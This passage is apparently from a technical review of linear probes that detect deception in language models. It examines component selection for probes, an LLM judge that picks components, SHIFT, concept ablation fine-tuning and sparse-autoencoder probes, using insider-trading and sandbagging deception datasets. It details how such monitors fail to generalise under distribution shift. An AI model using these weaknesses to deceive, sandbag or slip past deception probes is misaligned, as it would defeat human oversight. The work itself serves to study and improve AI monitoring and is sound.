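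One would expect an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging if several of the components that best separate sandbagging responses behave like B. These components would correlate with lying in the roleplaying scenarios but with honest effort in the sandbagging data.

### Which components the search picks

The table lists the components Yoo and Skapars report for the source ranking and for the greedy search on each whole target, reordered by variance.

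| Selection | Components | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Source ranking | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12, 18, 21, 22, 27, 41 | 8 |
| Greedy, insider trading report | 6, 9, 14, 25, 26, 57, 62, 66, 70, 78, 89, 93, 97 | 62 |
| Greedy, insider trading confirm | 28, 32, 53, 71, 77, 81, 86 | 71 |
| Greedy, sandbagging | 9, 19, 33, 37, 41, 43, 44, 46, 48, 51, 54, 57, 62, 81, 86 | 46 |

The source probe relies on low-numbered components, including all of the first eight. This fits the bias toward high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues attribute to the penalty on the weights. The greedy sets consist mostly of higher-numbered components, and only two of the source probe's fifteen components, PC6 and PC41, appear in any greedy set.

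The greedily selected sets have median component numbers of 62, 71 and 46, scattered around the median of about 50 expected from a random draw from 100 components. The sets look more like a random sample with the first few components left out, so they don't show that high-numbered components are especially good at transfer.

The paper's text gives 14 components for the sandbagging set, but its table lists 15. The overlap that Yoo and Skapars report for sandbagging, discussed next, fits a set of 14.

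Yoo and Skapars compared the greedy sets with the target ranking using the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was 0.182 for insider trading report (four shared components), 0.167 for sandbagging (four) and 0.077 for insider trading confirm (one). Random sets of the same sizes would share about 1.7, 2 and 0.5 components on average, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance would give, although Yoo and Skapars stress how low the figures are. A component that separates the target classes is more likely to be useful, but separation by itself is a poor guide.

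The greedy sets for different targets share few components. The sets for insider trading report and sandbagging share PC9, PC57 and PC62, and those for insider trading confirm and sandbagging share PC81 and PC86. The two insider trading sets share none, although their datasets come from the same scenario. The overlaps total five components, and random sets of the same sizes would share about four.

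The experiment found three subspaces, each suited to one target. The lists of selected components provide no evidence of a single subspace that would suit all three targets, but they don't rule one out. Components that are uncorrelated in the source can be correlated in a target, so two different sets could still produce similar scores there. Choosing components on one target and measuring the probe on another would test this directly, but Yoo and Skapars don't report such a test.

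### How much target information the choice contains

The greedy search is impractical as it stands. On insider trading report, it needs about 200 labelled target examples, and training a probe directly on those examples is simpler and worked slightly better (0.936 against 0.929). Direct training had a larger advantage on sandbagging (0.869 against 0.832). Yoo and Skapars say that the greedy score is an upper bound on transfer, not an unbiased estimate of it. Strictly speaking, it isn't an upper bound, because the search never removes a component after adding it and can miss better combinations.

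Researchers in domain generalisation, who study classifiers that have to work on unseen kinds of data, have long dealt with this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, use the term "oracle selection" for choosing a method's settings on the test domain. They want papers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test domain, since with unlimited access one could just train on it. They allowed 20 settings per algorithm in their own experiments and still didn't consider the result a valid benchmark. The greedy search makes far more comparisons, fitting 864 probes per fold to choose 8 components and 1,480 to choose 15, including the final round in which nothing improves.

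Testing on a held-out fifth of the target protects the main results from the bias that arises when the same examples are used to choose features and to score them. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, a study of ovarian cancer detection, cites an experiment in which this mistake led to perfect classification of completely fake data. Yoo and Skapars ran the greedy search on the whole target dataset for the comparison with the two rankings, so that comparison lacks this protection. They report that the greedy scores changed only slightly, so the bias was probably small.

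Held-out examples don't protect against a subtler problem, which is that the choice of components can itself encode a good deal of what the target labels contain. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 15 components out of 100. Suppose that each of the 100 components separates the target classes by 0.4 standard deviations, and that the source labels say nothing about the sign of the gap. Each component alone then has an AUROC of either 0.61 or 0.39 on the target, depending on whether its source weight happens to have the right sign. About 50 will have the right sign by luck. A search that picks 15 of those and weights them equally reaches a separation of

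0.4 × √15 ≈ 1.55

standard deviations, if the components are uncorrelated. That is an AUROC of 0.86, and it would hold up on held-out target examples, because the gaps in the target are real. But nothing has transferred. The source contributed random signs, and the target labels picked out the ones that were correct.

The real source labels are surely better than random, since the full-space probe scored above 0.5 on all three targets, but the signs they give weak components may be close to random. With 59 honest and 172 deceptive examples, a component unrelated to deception will typically show a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations between the two classes in the source by chance, and the probe will give it some weight. The greedy search can keep the component if the sign of that weight suits the target.

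One could measure this effect by shuffling the source labels and running the search again. If the shuffled version also reached 0.8 or more on sandbagging, the greedy result would be weak evidence of features shared between the two datasets. Yoo and Skapars don't report such a test, but they found that transfer improved when a language-model judge selected the components without any target labels. That improvement can't come from fitting the choice to the target.

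### Comparisons that are missing

Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they tested only one model and one source dataset. They ran three of the twelve possible source-target combinations of their four datasets, and they consider one of these, insider trading confirm, uninformative because the full-space probe already did so well. Several simpler explanations for the gains have also not been ruled out.

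The most basic missing control is a random subset of components. On average, 15 components drawn at random from the 100 would include only two or three of the 15 that the source probe relies on most. If those 15 are what hurts generalisation, a random subset might beat the full-space probe without any search. The top-variance control can't test for this, because ten of its 15 components are also among the 15 that the source probe relies on most.

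In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions in the role of deceptive characters, such as a "spin doctor", and honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character, ran PCA on these averages and trained probes on the first three components, which required no target labels. They compared these probes with probes on the full space, on random subspaces and on principal components of the training dataset's activations. The probes on the characters' components outperformed the full-space probes for most pairs of different datasets, but sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

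Yoo and Skapars also used the same penalty strength throughout. The penalty favours high-variance components, so weakening it might have had some of the same effect as removing them.

Whitening the 100 components would be a more thorough version of the same test, since it equalises the penalty across them and needs no target labels. If the source probe fails mainly because it favours high-variance components, whitening should recover much of the gain. If it fails because some components have gaps of opposite sign in the source and the target, as A and B do in the example above, whitening won't fix them. Yoo and Skapars didn't run this comparison, which would help to separate the two explanations. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe another variant that whitens unlabelled target data with its own covariance, whereas Yoo and Skapars apply the source's means and standard deviations to every dataset.

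They didn't compare difference-of-means probes either. In Bürger and colleagues' role-play test, most of TTPD's advantage seemed to come from how it estimates the direction, and part of the gain here could have the same source.

### Removing the top components from word vectors

The idea that the largest components get in the way is older than language-model probes. Yoo and Skapars cite *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017), which studied word vectors, fixed lists of usually about 300 numbers, each representing one word. Mu and Viswanath found that all the vectors in a set share a large common part, and that most of the remaining variation lies along a few directions. They subtracted the average vector, then deleted the top components. Their rule of thumb is to delete about one component for every 100 dimensions, and they deleted three from word2vec and two from GloVe, both popular sets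 of word vectors.

"All-but-the-Top" deletes the strongest principal components from word vectors. It presents this as counterintuitive, because removing noise with PCA usually means dropping the weakest components and keeping the strongest. The top components turned out to encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning. After the deletion, the vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, by 1.7 points on average over seven datasets, although one of the fourteen individual scores fell. The average gain on sentence similarity was 4% over 21 datasets, and 34 of 40 combinations improved when the vectors were used as inputs to neural text classifiers. The gain on analogy questions was only 0.4%, which the paper attributes to the method of solving them. That method subtracts one word vector from another, which already cancels part of what the deletion removes.

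These tests are only loosely comparable to probes. Most of them compare vectors by cosine similarity, which has no learned weights, so a direction with very large variance dominates the result whether or not it is relevant. A probe can learn to give such a direction no weight, and the direction causes errors only if it also predicts the label in the source data. Mu and Viswanath also deleted the same few components for every task, while the greedy search picks a different set for each target and sometimes keeps low-numbered components such as PC6.

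Deleting the top components doesn't help every model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, applied the technique to 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, and measured the rank correlation between the cosine of two sentences' vectors and their labelled similarity. In nine of the models, a single coordinate held an unusually large share of the variance. Deleting the top ten components from these models raised the average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten models, it lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the top components carried useful information. Deleting ten random directions as a control had very little effect on the nine models, so their improvement came from removing the top components in particular, not from having fewer dimensions.

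Trained probes show the same split between models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise which of ten languages a word came from. It compared probes on the top components, which together held 98% of the variance, with probes on the remaining components. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, probes on the top components were close to chance, while probes on the remaining 2% of the variance were at least 99% accurate. In two other families, OPT and XGLM, probes on the top components did as well as probes on the full activation at every layer, and probes on the remainder did poorly. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports a result closer to the OPT and XGLM pattern. Its difference-of-means probes for rhetorical questions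 performed almost as well when they read only the first 64 components.

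## Selecting components by interpreting them

The greedy search needs labelled target data, and variance is not a reliable substitute. Yoo and Skapars instead looked at what each component encodes and kept those whose meaning seemed likely to carry over to other kinds of deception. For example, one can guess without target data that denying an accusation is a better sign of lying than mentioning medical leave. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-5-mini make these guesses.

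### How the judge scores a component

For each of the 100 source components, Yoo and Skapars took the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They gave these examples to GPT-5-mini token by token, with each token's value along the component scaled to a whole number from −10 to 10. They also stated in the prompt that the examples came from role-play in which the model had a chance to lie.

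GPT-5-mini then described each end of the component and the contrast between them, and scored from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception in other data. It was instructed to give low scores to surface cues and task-specific phrasing, even if they correlated with deception in these examples, and to give 5 or more only to directions plausibly tied to a general deceptive strategy.

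No component scored above 6. Because the scores are noisy, Yoo and Skapars ran the judge twice and kept the components that scored 6 both times, which left 19. They then used the source labels to train a probe on those 19.

### Results and controls

| Target | Full-space probe | 19 judged components | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

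Yoo and Skapars measure success as the share of the gap between the full-space probe and the greedy search that the judge's selection closes:

insider trading report: (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) = 0.175 / 0.223 ≈ 78%

sandbagging: (0.662 − 0.606) / (0.832 − 0.606) = 0.056 / 0.226 ≈ 25%

On insider trading confirm, where the full-space probe already did well, most of the methods did about equally well.

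One control used the 19 components with the highest variance. The judge's 19 components beat it by wide margins on insider trading report and sandbagging. The other control used the 81 components the judge did not select, and it did worse than the judge's 19 on all three targets.

Neither control replaces the missing comparison with random sets, because both keep most of the components that mislead the source probe. The five components with the most influence on that probe are PC4, PC7, PC8, PC11 and PC12. The top 19 by variance include all five, and the 81 left over include at least four. Only PC4 received the judge's top score, but a random set of 19 would also include about one of the five.

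Insider trading confirm gives somewhat better evidence for the judge. Only the 81-component probe did clearly worse there, although the full-space probe can read the same misleading components, so the 19 missing components must have contained something useful for that target.

### What the descriptions contain

Yoo and Skapars print the judge's comments on some of the components. The table summarises eight of these comments and lists the targets for which the greedy search also chose each component.

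| Component | Contrast described by the judge | Score | Greedy search chose it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC4 | denying or admitting | 6 | none |
| PC7 | denying or deflecting, or admitting | 3 | none |
| PC8 | denying or making excuses, or admitting | 4 | none |
| PC9 | medical leave or project status | 3 | report, sandbagging |
| PC57 | denying or minimising, or giving incriminating details | 6 | report, sandbagging |
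| PC62 | denying or deflecting, or giving details | 6 | report, sandbagging |
| PC81 | admitting, or denying and hedging | 3 | confirm, sandbagging |
| PC86 | hedging and defensive, PR-style wording | 6 | confirm, sandbagging |

The judge wrote that PC62 reflects "a general deception-relevant behavior", and that PC9 "mainly picks up domain-specific lexical cues".

Of the five components that the greedy search chose for more than one target, three (PC57, PC62 and PC86) got the top score. Nineteen components picked at random from the 100 would include at least three of these five only about 5% of the time. The overlap is larger than chance would suggest, but a sample of five is very small.

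Most of the descriptions in the table are about denial, which may help explain why the judge did so much better on insider trading report than on sandbagging. A trader who hides the use of inside information comes close to denying it, whereas a sandbagging model just gives a bad answer. Yoo and Skapars attribute the small gain on sandbagging to the fact that it differs more from the source. But denial can't be the whole explanation, because the greedy search also chose PC57, PC62 and PC86 for sandbagging.

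### How far to trust the scores

The method uses no target data, but its prompt names deception as the thing to detect, so the scores partly reflect GPT-5-mini's prior concept of deception. This is legitimate, since anyone building a deception probe knows what it is for. But the method will tend to miss forms of deception that don't fit that concept, and a monitor may need to catch those forms.

The scores are also coarse and inconsistent. The judge described PC4, PC7 and PC8 in nearly the same terms and noted that all three rely partly on surface cues such as an explicit "No", yet scored them 6, 3 and 4 respectively. Yoo and Skapars set the cut-off at 6 because no component scored higher, which leaves the 19 components that reached it unranked.

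Each description is based on at most 16 of the 231 source examples, all from the two extremes. A pattern among the eight highest examples may not hold for the rest, but the probe's weights depend on all 231. The examples also come only from roleplaying, so the judge has to guess whether a contrast would look the same in other settings.

A more basic problem is that a component may not correspond to any single feature. Suppose two uncorrelated features lie along the perpendicular unit vectors f and g and have the same variance. Every direction in their plane then has that variance too, so PCA might return f and g or, equally well, (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2, which each mix the two features equally. If the feature along f indicates deception in general and the one along g is a quirk of the source, keeping either mixed component keeps some of the quirk, and keeping both lets the probe use either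 feature. When the variances are close but not equal, sampling noise can cause similar mixing.

This mixing is probably worse among the high-numbered components, because their variances tend to be close together. These components also match sparse autoencoder (SAE) features less closely, with a rank correlation of −0.857 between component number and similarity to the best-matching feature. The greedy search mostly picked components from the middle and upper part of the numbering, where the descriptions are likely to be least reliable.

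*SAE-Audit* (2026) checks such descriptions by having one language model name a feature and another pick out the passages where the feature is active, given only the name. In a task about whether clinical trials are completed, 46% of SAE features passed, compared with 25% of individual neurons and 20% of random directions. In a harder version, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%. The study didn't test principal components, but like neurons and random directions, they usually have a non-zero value on every input. Yoo and Skapars don't report such a check. They also note that they never removed the high-scoring components from the running model to see whether its behaviour changed as the descriptions would suggest.

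### Removing a known nuisance from an image model

A judge's task is easier when the researcher already knows what to remove. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrix of each attention head in CLIP into singular vectors, the main directions along which the head writes its output. CLIP represents images and text in the same vector space, so they could describe each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases, without looking at any example images.

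GPT-5-mini then judged which descriptions were about backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set the strength of those directions to zero. On Waterbirds, the benchmark where the background is a spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1%, so the gain came from the judge's choice of directions. But this judge only had to recognise backgrounds, whereas Yoo and Skapars' judge had to predict which signs of deception would generalise.

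### SHIFT

A person can also do the judging, as in SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, where the task is to identify each person's profession. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

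The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model. It read the activations from the second-to-last layer, averaged over the biography. SHIFT uses SAEs to write the activations at many points in the model as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the SAE fails to reproduce. The method has four steps:

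1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each fᵢ were zero, and list the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each listed feature, looking at the text that activates it most and the words it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero while the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data.

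For Pythia, Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features on the list irrelevant to profession. For example, they removed a feature that responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". They kept one that responds to words such as "nurse" and "RN".

Marks and colleagues also tried choosing a subspace by meaning more directly. They took the activations for 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and subtracted their average from each. They then gave a probe only the cosines between each biography's activation and the 20 resulting vectors. Apart from scaling each activation to unit length, this restricts the probe to a subspace of dimension k ≤ 20.

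The table shows accuracy on profession, then accuracy on the worst of the four groups. The Pythia figures are from Marks and colleagues. The comparison on the two larger models is from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, biased data | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
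| 20 keywords | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.9 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched or slightly exceeded a probe trained on balanced data. On the Gemma models, most of the gain came from the retraining, which used only the biased data. With the gender features removed, the probe had to fit profession instead. The keyword probe was much simpler and did about as well on the largest model.

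On Pythia, the features people chose were also at least as good as those chosen with labels. Marks and colleagues used gender labels from the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these features gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT without retraining (88.5%), but a lower worst-group accuracy (62.9% compared with 76.0%). Marks and colleagues had to abandon a version of SHIFT based on individual neurons because they couldn't interpret the neurons. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential units in this task from 0 to 100, giving the SAE features an average of 81.5 and the neurons 36.0.

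SHIFT can separate two features that are perfectly correlated in the source because its SAEs learned their features from a large collection of general text, where the two vary separately. Choosing among source components can't separate them, as in the earlier two-feature example. Where the directions come from may therefore matter as much as who judges them.

A person still has to inspect the features, but finding them can be faster. Yin and colleagues fitted a sparse linear classifier to the SAE features at one layer and had a person check those with the largest weights. On Pythia, the search took 36.5 seconds, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, not counting the inspection. After retraining, accuracy was about one percentage point higher than SHIFT's on each model.

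### Is the biography task too easy?

The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that simpler methods can solve this task. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, then training a probe on layer 1 of Pythia, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, accuracy was only 86.5%.

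Much of SHIFT's effect also comes from features of individual words. Removing only the ten features at the input embeddings, before any layer has combined information across words, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% when all 55 were removed. So SHIFT may have done little more here than delete gendered words, and it might fail on a nuisance that no list of words captures.

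One commenter on the post agreed with the criticism but pointed out that SHIFT can reveal an unnoticed spurious feature, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the feature beforehand. That would help with features such as instruction-following in truth probes, which researchers had to discover through failures.

The post suggests that a better test would be to improve the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with SHIFT. Yoo and Skapars' experiment is close to this because it uses the same deception datasets, but it keeps components instead of removing them, and they are principal components instead of SAE features. Its weaker result on sandbagging suggests that choosing components by meaning is harder when the nuisance isn't as obvious as gender.

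### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The same idea can apply when fine-tuning a language model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, and it can teach unwanted behaviour along with the intended task. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that, according to Yoo and Skapars, uses automatic descriptions to identify concepts and removes them during fine-tuning to reduce misaligned behaviour. Yoo and Skapars based their own interpretation step partly on this work.

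A standard way to remove unwanted directions is the projection that INLP uses, applied here at every training step. Moving an activation along a removed direction then has no effect on the loss, so training does not push the model to use that direction at that point in the model. A restricted probe cannot read the removed directions either, but here the model's own weights adapt to the restriction. SHIFT falls in between, because it removes features from the model's computation but retrains only the probe.

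According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, concept ablation fine-tuning and other follow-ups to SHIFT have had promising results on more complex datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the removal step with a subspace found without interpreting any components. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses after instructions describing either a reckless speaker or a cautious one. The main differences between the two sets of activations defined the subspace.

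Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing it only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, prevented only 36% of the misalignment. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension throughout fine-tuning left the rate at 27.5%.

The intervention also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf's measure of how well the model had learned the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. Some drop was unavoidable, because the task was to give bad advice and the measure used the same alignment ratings as the main result. Nadaf didn't test whether the model had lost only its tendency to misbehave or also its ability to portray a bad character.

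## Sparse autoencoder features as the basis

SHIFT's features came from general text, whereas Yoo and Skapars took their principal components from a few hundred role-play examples. If the origin of the directions matters, SAE features, also called latents, should be a better basis for a probe than source components. Several groups have tested probes on SAE features, and the ordinary full-space probe usually did better under distribution shift.

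### What a probe on latents reads

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into latent values,

z_i = σ(e_i·x + c_i)

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as the same kind of weighted sum as in SHIFT, without the error term,

x̂ = Σᵢ z_i d_i + b

The SAE learns the vectors e_i and d_i for each latent, along with the offsets c_i and b. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping the number of active latents small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents on Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions. In the SAE they used for their shifted datasets, about 114 of 131,000 latents are active on a typical token.

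A latent probe is a linear classifier fitted to the values of k selected latents. Its score isn't a linear function of the activation, because the encoder applies the nonlinearity σ. An active latent with weight v_i and encoder direction e_i adds v_i e_i to the direction the probe reads, and an inactive latent adds nothing. The direction therefore changes with the set of active latents, whereas a probe on principal components reads the same direction for every example.

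One reason to expect probes on sparse autoencoder latents to transfer better was that the autoencoder is trained on broad text, which had helped SHIFT. The other was that if each latent stands for one concept, a probe that reads only a few latents has little room to combine many weak spurious patterns.

But someone still has to choose the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked them by the gap between the classes in the source,

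|average z_i over positives − average z_i over negatives|

and fitted a logistic regression to the top k, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. This rule uses only source labels, so it can't distinguish core features from spurious ones. Suppose an SAE had one latent for each feature in the earlier two-feature example. The rule would rank the spurious latent first, because the spurious feature separates the source classes by a wider gap.

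### Eight shifted datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with full-space logistic regression on eight transfer tasks, and logistic regression usually did better. They trained each probe on last-token activations at layer 20 from ordinary data, then tested it on 300 shifted examples. For two tasks, on grammar and entailment, the shifted examples were harder versions from an existing benchmark. Three tasks involved detecting a phrase such as "living room", and the shifted text was in another language. The other three involved classifying historical figures, for example by whether a person was a politician, and the shifted versions altered the spelling of the names or used cartoon characters.

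To test whether spurious latents were the cause, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks where the SAE probe did badly and kept the top eight latents for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance, after being told to mark down any that looked spurious given the shift. Keeping only the latent o1 ranked highest raised AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. It didn't help on the politician task, which seemed to need all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so they concluded that spurious latents weren't the main problem.

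The "living room" task shows that a latent with a sensible description can also fail because it represents an English phrase. The best latent, described as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French test set. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

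The same task shows the risk of choosing latents by their descriptions. o1 ranked a latent for scientific experiments and laboratory equipment last, but it had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text, at 0.65. Either its description was wrong or the test set had a spurious feature of its own.

A commenter on the blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objected to using the same layer for every task. A concept might have a few clean latents at one layer and none at another, which would hurt a sparse probe more than a full-space probe. The eight shifted tests don't address this objection.

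### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in more depth in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Their probes had to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model complied. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) and harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 shifted prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

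The full-space probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted prompts. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAE had been trained on too little chat text, so they trained it further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

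The full-space probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could not meaningfully outperform it. The result shows that restricting a probe to SAE latents can hurt performance, but not whether the restriction helps on data where the full-space probe fails, such as the sandbagging data.

The SAE also helped the full-space probe by exposing a flaw in the training data. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the full-space probe would presumably have learned them too. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues found, through a latent for punctuation, that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI-written text tended to end in a full stop. They could also find this without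 an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over general text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

### Why other studies favoured SAE probes

Two studies report better results for SAE probes. In one, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers at Anthropic to detect prompts about biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The raw-activation classifier did slightly better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

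Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. The SAE probes were generally better at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions in new data of the same kind as the training data.

Both studies used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a text. If a latent represents a concept, this value shows how strongly the concept appears anywhere in the text. A probe on the last token can miss a concept that the model doesn't carry forward to that token.

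| Study | SAE probe reads | Full-space probe reads | Better on similar data | Better under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | last token | last token | usually full-space | usually full-space |
| Smith and colleagues | maximum or one token | maximum or one token | about equal | full-space |
| Bricken and colleagues | maximum or last token | maximum or last token | SAE, slightly | SAE on translations, full-space on human-written prompts |
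| Tillman and Mossing | maximum | last token | usually SAE | full-space in two of four tests |

Pooling also makes the choice of baseline important. The maximum of a raw coordinate means little, because each coordinate mixes many features and the maxima of different coordinates come from different tokens. Max-pooling raw activations lowered performance for Tillman and Mossing and worked poorly for Kantamneni and colleagues, although it helped on Bricken and colleagues' synthetic prompts. A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used

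score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t and the weights aₜ, which sum to 1, come from a softmax over the dot products q·xₜ. The probe learns both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, the direction it reads.

The comparison covered 60 datasets without a distribution shift. SAE probes on the last token beat full-space probes on 2.2% of the datasets. Max-pooling the SAE latents across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the full-space probes could also use learned pooling. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading more of the text.

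Pooling doesn't always help. Smith and colleagues gained little from it, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn. Tillman and Mossing found that reading only the last token worked better than pooling for detecting sentiment in film reviews when training data were scarce.

The amount of training data explains less of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues varied it from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no average benefit from adding SAE probes at any size. They got the same result when they varied the class balance and the share of wrong labels.

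The advantage Tillman and Mossing found for SAE probes didn't carry over reliably to shifted data. They tested harassment and violence probes on two shifts, from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In two of the four tests, SAE probes transferred worse than last-token probes with the same source performance. The SAE probes did poorly on the language shift. Because the comparison matches probes on source performance, an SAE probe that starts ahead could still end up level with a last-token probe on the shifted data.

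It was more reliable to add a question about harassment or violence after the text and read the model's last token after the question. A full-space probe on that token transferred at least as well as the plain last-token probe in all four tests, but needed extra computation for each text.

Bricken and colleagues' SAE classifier handled translation well, but the other two groups' SAE probes did not. One possible reason is the SAEs' training data. For the translation test, Bricken and colleagues used an SAE trained mostly on biology text, which may have given it more general latents for biological concepts. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on general text and conversations, with nothing specific to the classification tasks. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

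### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that full-space probes have a problem of their own, which appears when familiar features occur in new combinations. They start from the idea that an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions,

x = Σᵢ z_i d_i

with more concepts than dimensions but only a few active at once. Even if the label depends on a single z_i, there may be no linear probe that recovers it from x.

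For example, three concepts could lie in two dimensions, with A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (−1, −1). An input is positive if A is active. The source data contain the pairs A–B and B–C, and the target data contain the new pair A–C.

| Active concepts | Activation | Label | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1, B at 4 | (1, 4) | positive | source |
| B at 1, C at 1 | (−1, 0) | negative | source |
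| A at 1, C at 4 | (−3, −4) | positive | target |

The negative example lies halfway between the two positives, so its score on any linear probe is the average of theirs. A probe that ranks the source examples correctly must therefore rank the target positive below the negative. No choice of subspace can fix this, because a linear probe restricted to a subspace is still a linear probe.

Sparse coding can. It looks for the smallest set of active concepts that produces the activation. If strengths can't be negative, the only way to make (−3, −4) from at most two concepts is A at 1 and C at 4, which shows that A is active. In general, the method solves a separate problem for each example,

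minimise ½‖x − Σᵢ h_i d_i‖² + λ Σᵢ |h_i|

where the h_i are the estimated strengths and λ controls how strongly the solution favours few active concepts. An SAE's encoder only approximates this solution in a single step, and it learns the approximation from the combinations in its training data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data where they knew the true directions. With those directions, solving for each example's code gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the method had to learn the directions too, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned poor directions and was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

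They then kept an SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with the per-example method. Accuracy barely improved, because many of the directions were wrong. So the proposed remedy depends on a better way to learn the directions.

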